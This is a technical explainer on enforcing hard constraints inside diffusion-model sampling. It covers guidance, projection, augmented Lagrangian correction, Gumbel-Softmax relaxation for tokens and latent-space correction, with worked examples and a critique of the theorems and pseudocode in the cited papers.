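# Enforcing output constraints inside diffusion-model sampling with symbolic tests and black-box filters

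## How diffusion models generate, and where a constraint can be applied

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a sample through many small denoising steps. Diffusion became the standard way to generate images, and researchers now also use it for audio, video, text, molecules and robot paths. A trained model's outputs resemble its training data, but they can still break rules. For example, an ordinary-looking molecule can contain a fragment that chemists associate with toxicity, and a smooth robot path can run through a wall. A *constraint* is a condition that every output must satisfy, and the *feasible set* is the set of outputs that satisfy it.

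Neurosymbolic control tests the unfinished sample during denoising and uses optimisation or search to adjust it until it passes. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) applies one version of this idea to molecules, robot paths and material microstructures. The name "neurosymbolic diffusion" also refers to other methods. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion to predict the symbols that a reasoning program takes as input. *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to solve Sudoku and mazes.

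### Continuous data

Training begins by destroying data. In the forward process, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) sets it out, each step shrinks the sample slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

The schedule $\beta_t$ sets how much noise is added at step $t$. After enough steps, no trace of the original remains. This process involves no learning and is used to supply noisy examples whose clean originals are known.

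To run the process backwards, the sampler has to know which way to move a noisy sample. That direction is the *score*, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the gradient of the log-density of the data at noise level $t$. It points towards regions where samples are more common. A neural network, the denoiser, learns to estimate it. Nobody needs to know the density itself: Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that a network recovers the score by solving a regression problem on noise that the training procedure added. Christopher and colleagues write the reverse step as

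$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t + \gamma_t\, s_\theta(x_t, t) + \sqrt{2\gamma_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $s_\theta$ is the learned score, $\gamma_t$ the step size and $\epsilon$ fresh Gaussian noise. Repeating this step from pure noise down to $t=0$ is the *sampling loop*. The step size and the noise shrink along the way, so early steps settle the coarse layout and late steps settle detail.

Christopher and colleagues treat the late steps as plain gradient ascent on the log-density, because the noise term vanishes. This lets them recast sampling as an optimisation problem and add a constraint to it. Their treatment is a simplification, because the noise term shrinks with the square root of the step size, more slowly than the step size itself. Without noise, the loop would climb to the nearest peak instead of drawing varied samples from the distribution.

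At every step the denoiser also gives an estimate of the finished sample. For continuous data, this estimate is an average over all the clean samples that could have produced the current noisy one, and early in sampling those can differ widely. Suppose a robot can go around an obstacle on the left or on the right. The average of the two paths goes through the obstacle, so the early estimate fails a collision test even though every likely final path would pass.

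### Tokens

Text, and the strings in which chemists write molecules, consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and there is no such thing as adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word. Discrete diffusion models replace tokens instead. In the notation of Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, the forward process is

$$q(x_t \mid x_0) = \mathrm{Cat}\big(x_t;\ \alpha_t x_0 + (1-\alpha_t)\,\nu\big)$$

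Each token keeps its value with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise takes a value drawn from a noise distribution $\nu$. As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ falls until only noise is left.

The two main variants differ in their choice of $\nu$. In masked diffusion, $\nu$ puts all its weight on a special blank token, and generation means filling in blanks. In uniform diffusion, $\nu$ spreads its weight evenly over the vocabulary, so the loop starts from random tokens. *ParallelBench* (2025) points out that this makes the denoiser's job harder, because it must recover the original tokens without blanks to show which ones are wrong.

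That difference matters for constraints. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that a plain masked model cannot revise a token once it has filled it in. The forward process never unmasks anything, so training gives the reverse process no examples of revision. Developers work around this by *remasking*, or turning some finished tokens back into blanks. A uniform model can change any token at any step. Masked models typically train faster and predict text better, while uniform models are easier to control.

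In both variants the denoiser outputs a probability vector at each position, with one number for every entry in the vocabulary. Taking the most likely token at each position turns these vectors into readable text that a test can check. However, the model chooses the tokens of a single step independently of one another, so it can produce mismatches. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been fine.

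Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a uniform model with openly released weights. Its sampling loop begins with 256 random tokens. At each step, the model computes the probability vectors, samples a token at every position, keeps the tokens it is most certain of, up to a fixed error budget, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. The loop stops once average uncertainty is very low and the most likely text is the same in two successive steps. It takes about 12 steps on average, with a limit of 48.

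### A draft of the whole output

Most language models write from left to right. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Discrete Diffusion Models* that such a model can neither correct an early mistake in light of later text nor satisfy a constraint that spans the whole sequence. For example, one of the tasks that Cardei and colleagues use is to write a sentence whose third-to-last word is "mankind". A left-to-right model has to produce that word before it has written the end of the sentence. A diffusion model has a complete draft at every step, however rough, so a short program can check the word's position by counting back from the end. Cardei and colleagues' method relies on this property.

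Large text diffusion models, though, often refine one block at a time rather than the whole output. DiffusionGemma works in blocks of 256 tokens and can't change a block once it is finished. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 32 tokens for LLaDA and 16 for Nemotron Diffusion, two other open models. A requirement on a two-page document therefore runs into the left-to-right problem again, because earlier blocks are fixed before later ones are generated.

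Early drafts also carry little information about the final sample. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) shows this with an exact calculation for a two-dimensional toy problem. The data form eight clusters, and 37.5% of the data lie in the feasible set, which is a half-plane. The calculation gives the probability that a noisy point came from a clean sample in the half-plane. At low noise, this probability depends sharply on the point's position. As noise increases, it approaches 37.5% everywhere. One can run the test at the first step, but failing it then is weak evidence that the final sample will fail.

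### Kinds of test

A *symbolic test* is an explicit rule or program that returns pass or fail. Christopher and colleagues use five of the BRENK filters, a set of rules that flag undesirable molecular fragments such as aldehydes. A *learned filter* is a trained classifier whose score is used as a proxy for a property that has no exact test. Cardei and colleagues fine-tune the language model GPT-Neo on a public collection of labelled comments to score the toxicity of text, and require the score to stay below a chosen threshold.

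A *black-box filter* returns a verdict or a score but no gradient, so its output can show that a sample failed but not which small change would help. One example is the synthetic-accessibility scorer in the chemistry toolkit RDKit, which rates how hard a molecule would be to make. The term refers to what a test returns to the sampler, regardless of how the test works inside, so this category overlaps with the other two. For example, a moderation service that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" is both a learned filter and a black box.

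Because the RDKit scorer provides no gradient, Cardei and colleagues train a *surrogate*, a differentiable model that approximates it. The sampler then optimises against the surrogate, whose score for a particular molecule can differ from RDKit's, so it matters that they count violations with an external scorer and not with the surrogate.

### Where a requirement can act

A requirement can act before the loop starts, at two points during it, or after it ends.

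Before the loop, the developer can train the model on labelled examples, then supply a label or written instruction at generation time, which is called *conditioning* or *prompting*. This takes little extra work and can be used for almost anything that can be described. But the model has only learned which outputs tend to go with which labels, and nothing checks the result. Christopher and colleagues write that conditioning "offers no reliability guarantees", and in their simulation of an object moving under a force field, the conditional model's violations do not settle at zero as the loop ends. If the condition enters through training, a new constraint can also require more training.

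*Guidance* changes the direction of each step. By Bayes' rule, the score of the samples that have property $c$ splits into two parts:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t)$$

The model already supplies the first. A classifier trained on noisy samples can supply the second, which the sampler adds with a weight $\omega$. Classifier-free guidance instead uses the difference between the network's output with the condition and its output without it. With an exact classifier and $\omega = 1$, guidance would sample from the correct conditional distribution. Real classifiers have to work on very noisy inputs, which Lai and colleagues list as a weakness of classifier guidance. Raising $\omega$ strengthens the effect of the condition but usually reduces the diversity of the samples.

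Hard constraints make this worse, because a pass/fail rule has no slope except at its boundary. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) reports that the guidance gradients become unstable and are informative only very close to the feasible set. One remedy is to learn, from pass/fail verdicts alone, the smooth probability $h_t$ that a noisy sample will end up feasible, and to follow the gradient of its logarithm. In the half-plane example above, where $h_t$ is exact, all 2,000 guided samples land in the feasible set, compared with 38.6% without guidance. The same paper also guides the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards grayscale pictures, using a trained approximation of $h_t$. The guidance weights shown are 35 and 75 instead of 1, and the paper reports that guidance "reduces colour", but not that it removes it.

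*Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) shows that the distance between the guided outputs and the true conditional distribution is at most the error of the pretrained model plus the error of the learned guidance. The share of infeasible outputs can be no larger than that distance, but it may still be above zero.

The third option is *correction inside the sampling loop*. At chosen steps, a solver replaces the current sample with a nearby one that passes the test. If the replacement is the nearest passing sample, the correction is a *projection*. Guidance applies a push of fixed strength without checking the result, whereas a correction continues until the sample passes or the solver stops without a solution. Methods differ in when they intervene. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) contrasts Projected Diffusion Models, which project during the reverse process, with HardFlow,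 which imposes the constraint only on the final sample, and Primal-Dual Inference, which requires outputs to satisfy the constraint only on average. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) corrects once per step, and only in the last, low-noise part of the loop.

The output passes if the last correction succeeds and no later step disturbs the sample. The feasibility guarantee of Christopher and colleagues covers convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their members. But the set of collision-free paths is not convex, as the example of the robot that can pass an obstacle on either side shows.

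After the loop, one can *check* the output and discard it if it fails, though this takes more samples as passing becomes rarer. One can also *repair* the output by running the solver once on the finished sample. Christopher and colleagues object that a repair does not take the score into account and can end far from anything the model would have produced. This is a fair point about quality, but a successful repair passes the test just as a successful correction inside the loop does. The reason to work inside the loop is that the remaining denoising steps can adapt the rest of the sample to the change.

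### What "guarantee" can mean

Papers in this field use the word "guarantee", and neighbours such as "certifiably consistent", for at least four different things.

Most often they mean that *the final sample passes the test*. Experiments measure this as the violation rate, the share of outputs that fail. A measured rate of zero is not a guarantee, because zero failures in 1,000 independent outputs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. A proof, or a final check that withholds failing outputs, can rule out failures altogether.

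A reader outside the field is more likely to think that *the test captures the requirement*. Christopher and colleagues define a "non-toxic" molecule as one that passes their five BRENK filters. A poison that contains none of the flagged fragments therefore counts as non-toxic, and improving the sampler will not change this. A test for a symbolic requirement, such as a letter count, can match the requirement exactly, but a learned filter is wrong wherever its classifier is, and an optimiser that searches for samples with good scores may well find those errors.

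It is a further claim that *the outputs still follow the constrained distribution*, the model's own distribution restricted to the feasible set $C$ and rescaled to sum to one:

$$p_C(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in C]}{\Pr(x \in C)}$$

A sampler that returned the same valid molecule every time would have a violation rate of zero but would fail this standard. Discarding samples that violate the constraint meets the standard exactly. Projection generally does not, because it moves infeasible samples to particular points of the feasible set, often on its edge, and those points then appear too often. *Predict-Project-Renoise* warns of this bias.

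The last question is *whether the procedure always finishes*. Discarding failed samples and drawing new ones has no limit on the number of attempts, and it never ends if the model gives feasible outputs zero probability. An iterative solver can stop at a maximum number of steps, as the one in Christopher and colleagues does, but the sample may still fail at that point. The designer then has to decide whether to release the sample anyway, try again from new noise, or return nothing.

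## The correction step inside the sampling loop

Guidance with logical formulas came first. Scassola, Saccani and colleagues (2023; published 2025), in *Zero-Shot Conditioning of Score-Based Diffusion Models by Neuro-Symbolic Constraints*, turned a formula into a gradient and added it to the score. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, instead used a solver to move each unfinished sample into the feasible set. Two methods from 2025, which share three authors and most of their algorithm, applied the solver to tokens. Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD), by Cardei and colleagues, handles only token sequences, while Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion (NSD), by Christopher and colleagues, also handles continuous data. Other groups use similar approaches. For example, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning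 and Control*, apply a constrained form of noisy gradient ascent to pretrained planning models.

### From a formula to a gradient

A pass/fail rule such as "alcohol content of at least 11%" has no useful gradient, so Scassola and colleagues replace each comparison with a smooth score:

$$c[a \ge b] = -\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-k(a-b)}\big)$$

The quantity $e^{c}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far a sample satisfies the rule. As the hardness parameter $k$ grows, $e^{c}$ approaches the original pass/fail rule. With $k=5$, $e^{c}$ is 0.27 for a wine at 10.8% alcohol, 0.5 at 11%, and 0.73 at 11.2%. The slope of $c$ is almost 5 at 10% alcohol and almost zero at 12%, so the correction pushes a failing wine steadily towards the limit and fades once the wine is safely past it.

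Longer formulas follow from three rules:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | $c_A + c_B$ |
| A or B | $\ln\!\big(e^{c_A} + e^{c_B} - e^{c_A + c_B}\big)$ |
| not A | $\ln\!\big(1 - e^{c_A}\big)$ |

These are the ordinary rules for probabilities of independent events, written in logarithms. The method rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B". The rule for "not" is numerically unstable, so the method pushes every negation down to the individual comparisons, where it flips the inequality sign instead.

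One of the paper's test formulas, for a table of white wines, requires a fixed acidity between 5 and 6 or between 8 and 9, an alcohol content of at least 11, and, if the residual sugar is at most 5, a citric acid value of at least 0.5. Because of the "or" between the acidity ranges, the gradient pulls the sample towards the range with the higher score. At an acidity of 6.2, the first range scores far higher, so the gradient pulls the sample down towards 6. At exactly 7, the two pulls cancel, and only the noise in the sampling loop can move the sample towards one of the ranges.

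The sampler then aims at a reweighted version of the model's distribution:

$$p^c(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{c(x)}$$

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the unknown normalising constant and leaves the model's score plus $\nabla c(x)$. This sum is exact only for samples without noise. There is no known formula for noisy samples, so Scassola and colleagues multiply $\nabla c$ by a weight that rises from 0 at full noise to 1 at no noise. After the loop, they can add more noisy gradient steps at the zero-noise level, where the sum is exact, to reduce the error from this approximation.

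The correction makes failing outputs less likely but doesn't rule them out, because $e^{c}$ never reaches zero. Suppose the model generates three wines at 10.8% alcohol for every one at 11.2%. The formula multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger wine by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The odds rise from 1:3 to 2.7:3, so the failing wine is still more common. A larger $k$ raises the odds further, but no finite $k$ removes the failing wine.

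In the wine experiment, 86% of guided samples satisfied the hard version of the formula. Rejection sampling, which draws from the soft target exactly, accepted only about 1.67% of the model's samples, and 92% of those satisfied the hard version. So, roughly, even a perfect sampler would have failed 8% of the time because of the softened rule, and the approximate gradients added about six percentage points to the failure rate. Guidance worked better with other rules. For example, on a table of census data, every guided sample met a formula about age, race and education.

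Scassola and colleagues also compared their method with Universal Guidance, an earlier technique that adds an optimisation phase to the sampling loop. In one task, two images of handwritten digits had to add up to ten according to a classifier. Soft guidance succeeded in about 96% of cases but generated only the pairs 2–8 and 4–6, while Universal Guidance succeeded every time and generated every possible pair. On the wine table, however, Universal Guidance nearly tripled the average distance from the exact sampler's distributions, from 0.10 to 0.29 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

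### Sampling as constrained optimisation

Projected Diffusion Models put optimisation at the centre. They rest on the approximate view of the sampling loop as gradient ascent on the log-density. On that view, an ordinary sampling loop already minimises the negative log-likelihood, a quantity that is low for samples the model finds plausible. Christopher and colleagues add the feasible set $C$ as a condition:

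$$\min_{x_T,\dots,x_1}\ \sum_{t=T}^{1} -\log q(x_t \mid x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_T,\dots,x_0 \in C$$

Optimisation theory has a standard recipe for such problems, *projected gradient descent*: take a gradient step as if there were no constraint, then move to the nearest point that satisfies it. The denoiser supplies the gradient, so the recipe needs no retraining. The sampling step becomes

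$$x_t^{\,i+1} = \mathcal{P}_C\!\Big(x_t^{\,i} + \gamma_t\, s_\theta(x_t^{\,i}, t) + \sqrt{2\gamma_t}\,\epsilon\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{P}_C$ is the projection and $i$ counts repeated updates at the same noise level. The projection follows every one of these updates. The fresh noise $\epsilon$ sits inside the brackets, so it cannot push the sample out of the feasible set again after the correction.

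The condition covers every intermediate sample, which is stricter than necessary because the user only sees $x_0$. For example, a material image might need exactly 1,000 dark pixels. Adding noise to an image that meets this constraint changes the count, so a typical noisy version of a feasible image is infeasible. Projecting the noisy version moves it away from the noisy images on which the denoiser trained. Christopher and colleagues use this effect as an argument against imposing constraints during training, where they expect projecting noisy samples to lower quality. The same concern applies to the early steps of sampling, but their method allows the projections to begin later in the loop, which also saves computing time.

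They argue that correcting early and often makes later corrections smaller. In their simulation of a moving object, the violation before each projection shrinks towards zero as the loop proceeds. They also compared repeated projection with a single correction at the end. For material images with a prescribed porosity, the single correction met the target but visibly damaged the image.

In the path-planning comparison, a conditional diffusion model found a collision-free path in 77.1% and 53.3% of single attempts on two maps with obstacles that were absent from training. Running a solver once on the finished path changed neither the success rates nor the path lengths at the reported precision, so it evidently fixed none of the failures. Projecting after every update raised the success rate to 100% on both maps. A likely reason is that a solver can't easily correct a finished path that runs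 through the middle of an obstacle, while inside the loop the next denoising step and its noise give the solver a new starting point.

### The nearest feasible sample

"Nearest" needs a measure of distance. For continuous data, Projected Diffusion Models and NSD use the squared Euclidean distance:

$$\mathcal{P}_C(x) = \arg\min_{y \in C}\ \lVert y - x \rVert_2^2$$

This suits pixel values and robot positions, where moving two coordinates by a small amount is a small change. A discrete diffusion model works with probability vectors, and for these CDD and NSD use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

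$$\mathcal{P}_C(x) = \arg\min_{y}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x \,\|\, y)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \arg\max(y) \in C, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x \,\|\, y) = \sum_v x(v)\,\ln\frac{x(v)}{y(v)}$$

Here $x$ is the vector from the denoiser and $y$ is the vector that replaces it. The divergence for a whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at each position. The solver changes probabilities, but the test is applied to the text formed by the most likely token at each position.

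Take one position and a vocabulary of three tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the rule forbids the first token. The cheapest way to stop it from leading alone is to make it share the lead with the second. The vector becomes 0.45, 0.45, 0.1, and the cost is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.45} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.45} \approx 0.173 - 0.122 = 0.051$$

Raising the third token to a shared lead instead would give 0.35, 0.3, 0.35, with a projection objective of about 0.198. Projection therefore selects the model's second choice, as desired. In practice, the solver has to go slightly past the tie, or the decoder may still pick the forbidden token.

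The projection leaves the forbidden first token with a probability of 0.45, whereas conditioning the vector on the ban would give 0, 0.75, 0.25. With real vocabularies too, the projection can never reduce a token's probability to zero if the denoiser gave it some weight, because the divergence grows without limit as $y(v)$ approaches zero. The constraint therefore holds only because the decoder takes the most likely token, and Cardei and colleagues state that they assume this greedy decoding. A loop that draws tokens at random, as DiffusionGemma's does, would pick the forbidden token from the projected vector 45% of the time.

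The set of permitted vectors isn't convex either. Both (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) satisfy the ban, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), gives the forbidden token the highest probability. NSD's feasibility guarantee covers the convex case, so it doesn't extend even to a ban on a single word.

Once a masked model has filled in a token, the vector at that position holds a 1 for that token and 0 for all others. By the definition above, a projection can still replace the token, at a distance of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. But the distance is the same for every alternative token, so it does not favour a sensible replacement over an absurd one. A uniform model can revise any token, so its later denoising steps have more chance to repair a poor replacement.

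### Raising the penalty step by step

Some projections have a direct solution. For example, a program can reach a target number of dark pixels by sorting the pixels and changing those closest to the threshold. In other experiments, CDD and NSD rely on search or hand-written repair rules. For tests with a usable gradient, they provide a general solver, the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones.

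The method needs a number that says how badly a sample fails. If some property $g(y)$ must not exceed a threshold $\tau$, the violation is $v(y) = \max(0,\ g(y) - \tau)$. It is zero for every sample that passes and grows with the excess. The solver then works on the function

$$\mathcal{L}(y; \lambda, \mu) = D(x, y) + \lambda\, v(y) + \frac{\mu}{2}\, v(y)^2$$

The first term is the Euclidean or KL distance from the uncorrected sample. The *multiplier* $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of violation adds to the objective, and the *penalty* $\mu$ makes large violations add disproportionately more. Each constraint has its own multiplier and penalty.

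Each round starts with an inner loop of gradient steps on the sample, $y \leftarrow y - \eta \nabla_y \mathcal{L}$, with step size $\eta$. The solver then raises the multiplier in proportion to the remaining violation, $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu\, v(y)$. Finally, it multiplies the penalty by a factor $\alpha > 1$, up to a ceiling, $\mu \leftarrow \min(\alpha\mu,\ \mu_{\max})$. According to the text of the NSD paper, the rounds continue until the violation falls below a tolerance $\delta$ or the solver reaches its maximum number of iterations.

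The pseudocode in both papers has this condition backwards. It runs the loop while the violation is below the tolerance, so it would return every failing sample unchanged and keep correcting samples that already pass. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the reported results would be impossible with it, but anyone who implements the method from the pseudocode has to reverse the inequality.

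As a one-dimensional example, suppose the uncorrected sample is 2 and the rule is $y \le 1$, so the correct projection is 1. The distance is $(y-2)^2$, the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, and the penalty $\mu$ starts at 1 and doubles each round. If the inner loop finds the exact minimum, it returns $y = (4 - \lambda + \mu)/(2 + \mu)$.

| Round | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Penalty $\mu$ | Sample $y$ | Violation |
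|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 2 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 4 | 1.111 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 1.778 | 8 | 1.022 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 1.956 | 16 | 1.002 | 0.002 |

In the first round the penalty is weak, and the best compromise lies a third of the way from 2 to 1. Each later round raises the multiplier, which penalizes the remaining violation more heavily. The multiplier approaches 2, which is how strongly the distance term pulls the sample back when it is at 1, so the two forces balance at the correct point.

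Both papers describe the procedure as a maximisation wrapped around a minimisation. In the example, the violation is zero at the true projection, so $\mathcal{L}$ there equals the plain distance, which is 1. The minimum of $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore a lower bound on that distance, whatever the multiplier and the penalty. Over the first four rounds, the outer loop raises this bound from 0.333 to 0.778, 0.963 and then 0.998, bringing it close to the true distance.

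Without the multiplier, reaching the accuracy of round five would require a penalty of about 808 instead of 16. The function would then be so steep that gradient descent would need very small steps. In this example, descent converges only if the step size is below $2/(2+\mu)$, or about 0.0025 for a penalty of 808, and larger steps overshoot by more each time. The penalty is capped for the same reason, since with a step size of 0.20 the inner loop would stop converging in round four.

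For toxicity, Cardei and colleagues use a multiplier of 0, a penalty of 1, a step size of 0.20, 10 inner steps per round and at most 1,000 rounds. For ease of synthesis, they use 100 inner steps and a step size of 1.0, and cap the penalty at 1,000. They also tested 36 combinations of step size, starting penalty and number of inner steps on the toxicity task, using the same 200 samples each time. Every sample met the toxicity threshold under every combination, so success on this task does not depend on a lucky choice of settings.

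The stopping rule determines what counts as a successful correction. With a tolerance of 0.01, the example stops in round five at 1.002, which still fails a strict test for "at most 1". An appendix to the NSD paper therefore proposes using the symbolic test itself to end the loop. If the loop ends because the test passed, the sample is sure to satisfy the test, whatever approximations the solver used.

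In the remaining case, the loop runs out of iterations. In exact arithmetic, this would happen in the example under the strict test, because $y$ approaches 1 from above but never reaches it. Aiming for a slightly stricter limit solves the problem. With a target of 0.99, round five gives 0.992, and the test passes.

A surrogate can cause a failure that is harder to fix. Suppose a molecule's score for difficulty of synthesis must not exceed 3.0, the surrogate estimates 2.9, and the real scorer gives 3.2. The test fails and the loop continues, but the surrogate's estimate of the violation is zero, so both penalty terms vanish and raising $\lambda$ or $\mu$ changes nothing. The only remaining term pulls the molecule back towards its uncorrected form. Christopher and colleagues write that the corrected sample will strictly satisfy the constraint "assuming strong convergence properties", an assumption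 that excludes cases like this one. A safety margin can guard against small surrogate errors, but not large ones.

### A gradient for the choice of token

With tokens, even a perfectly smooth scorer gives no usable gradient, because its only input is the decoded text. Lowering a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.59 leaves it the most likely one, so the text and the score stay the same. The gradient is zero until another token becomes the most likely, and then the score jumps.

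CDD and NSD close the gap with the *Gumbel-Softmax relaxation*, which replaces the all-or-nothing choice of a token with a smooth blend:

$$\psi(x)(v) = \frac{\exp\big((\ln x(v) + g_v)/T\big)}{\sum_{v'} \exp\big((\ln x(v') + g_{v'})/T\big)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how close the blend is to a single token, and each $g_v$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Without the noise, the vector 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 is unchanged at $T=1$, becomes 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 at $T=0.5$, and puts 99.9% of the weight on the first token at $T=0.1$. Every entry now responds to a small change in the probabilities, so the solver can compute how the violation would change and pass that information back to $y$. A low temperature gives blends that resemble real text but leaves little gradient when one token is far ahead, while raising it gives useful gradients but makes the blends less like real text.

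With Gumbel noise added, the relaxation approximates a random draw from the vector, although both papers present it as an approximation of taking the most likely token. The largest entry belongs to the first token in 60% of draws, to the second in 30% and to the third in 10%. Drawing at random and taking the most likely token differ little when one token has nearly all the probability. Near a tie such as 0.45 to 0.45, where projections tend to end up, the solver computes its gradient for one token about as often as for the other, while the test checks only the more likely one.

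Within one round, CDD measures the violation on the blend for its gradient steps and on the decoded text for its multiplier update. If the blend passes and the text fails, the multiplier keeps rising but has no effect on the gradient, for the same reason as with a mistaken surrogate. New noise can get the solver out of this state, because the next blend may fail and supply a gradient again.

The relaxation also requires a scorer that accepts a blend of tokens. A neural network can accept one because it first converts each token into a list of numbers, and it can take a weighted average of those lists. A chemistry program can't parse a string whose third symbol is 78% carbon and 20% oxygen, so symbolic programs still need a surrogate or a repair method that works without gradients.

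### Correcting an image through its decoder

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion and its relatives, denoise a *latent*, a compressed code for the image, instead of pixels. A separate network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. Working on the latent saves a great deal of computation, but the sampling loop never handles pixels, so a rule about dark pixels cannot be applied directly to the numbers in the latent.

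Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, start from the observation that one can decode a latent at any step. Their method decodes the current latent $z$ into an image $\mathcal{D}(z)$, measures the violation $g$ in that image, and asks how each number in the latent affected it. The decoder is a neural network, so the chain rule gives the answer:

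$$\nabla_z\, g(\mathcal{D}(z)) = J_{\mathcal{D}}(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x\, g(x)\Big|_{x = \mathcal{D}(z)}$$

The last factor specifies which pixels should change and in which direction. The matrix $J_{\mathcal{D}}$, which holds the decoder's sensitivities, converts this into changes to the latent. The decoder's weights stay frozen. The method takes a small step, decodes again, and repeats. The normal sampling loop then resumes with the corrected latent.

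The function it minimises combines the violation with a term that keeps the new image close to the old one:

$$g(\mathcal{D}(y)) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\lVert \mathcal{D}(y) - \mathcal{D}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, not a multiplier that rises from round to round. The minimiser is a *proximal operator*, a softer form of projection that becomes ordinary projection if $g$ is infinite for every image that fails.

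Two approaches that are more obvious did not work when Zampini and colleagues tried them on material images. One decoded the latent, projected the image, and encoded the result again. The other trained a network to correct latents directly. The researchers report that the outputs drifted so far from the training data that they left both methods out of the main comparison.

The method measures distance in the decoded image, which is sensible if the aim is a picture that looks much like the one before the correction. Because the decoder distorts distances, the correction is not a projection of the latent, according to the paper. For example, suppose a toy decoder cubes a single number, the latent is 1.26, and the rule accepts images of at most −1 or at least 8. The decoded image is about 2, so the nearest acceptable image is −1, at a distance of 3, compared with 6 for 8. In the latent, however,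 8 is nearer, because its code is 2, which is 0.74 away, while the code of −1 is −1, which is 2.26 away.

The same toy example shows how the correction can stall. Suppose the rule accepts only images of at most −1, a convex set. Small gradient steps lower the latent from 1.26 towards 0. The cube function is flat at 0, so the gradient passed back through the decoder shrinks towards zero, and the image gets stuck near 0 without satisfying the rule. A convex rule and a smooth decoder therefore don't guarantee that the correction succeeds, although real decoders have millions of outputs and are unlikely to be flat in every useful direction at once. For a strict guarantee, the first version of the paper relies on a final projection of the decoded image after the sampling loop ends, with no denoising step afterwards to smooth over the change.

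That version also prints its loop condition in the right direction, so the correction continues while the total is at or above the tolerance. But the total includes the distance term as well as the violation. If the nearest acceptable image is far from the current one, the distance alone can exceed the tolerance, and the loop as printed would not stop even at an image that satisfies the rule. An implementation should check the violation separately and limit the number of steps.

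The approach also applies to tests without a formula. A classifier can replace $g$, and for an engineering simulator, the method estimates a gradient from randomly perturbed designs.

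## What the convergence theorems prove

The convergence theorems in the NSD and CDD papers mostly describe how far a sample drifts out of the feasible set between two corrections. They assume that each correction succeeds, so they generally don't rule out a correction that stalls.

### Cheaper corrections late in the loop

The theorems in the NSD paper show that if a sample is corrected before a late denoising step, it ends the step closer to the feasible set, on average, than if it is left uncorrected. The distance left to correct tends to zero towards the end of the sampling loop.

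To put this formally, let $\mathcal{U}(x)$ be the result of one denoising update, and let $\mathrm{Error}(x, C)$ be the cost of projecting $x$ onto the feasible set $C$, which for continuous data is the squared distance. Let $\Phi$ be the most likely sample under the data distribution, and $\rho$ the point closest to $\Phi$ that a single gradient step can reach from anywhere in $C$. Christopher and colleagues assume that $C$ is convex. Theorem 1 adds the assumption that $\log p_{\text{data}}$ is convex, and concludes that from some time $\bar t$ onwards

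$$\lVert \mathcal{U}(x_t) - \Phi \rVert_2 \le \lVert \rho - \Phi \rVert_2$$

Theorem 2 concludes that, from the same time onwards,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Error}(\mathcal{U}(x_t), C)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Error}(\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P}_C(x_t)), C)\big]$$

Under Corollary 3, for every $\xi > 0$, however small, there is a time $t$ at which $\mathrm{Error}(\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P}_C(x_t)), C) \le \xi$.

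The corollary is the most useful of the three and the easiest to check. A projected sample lies in $C$, and the next update moves it by $\gamma_t s_\theta + \sqrt{2\gamma_t}\,\epsilon$, so its distance from $C$ is then at most the length of that move. In $d$ dimensions the expected squared length is $\gamma_t^2 \lVert s_\theta \rVert^2 + 2\gamma_t d$, which tends to zero with the step size $\gamma_t$ as long as the score stays bounded. For a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels and a step size of one millionth, the noise contributes about 0.13 to the expected squared length, or a typical change of 0.0014 per pixel.

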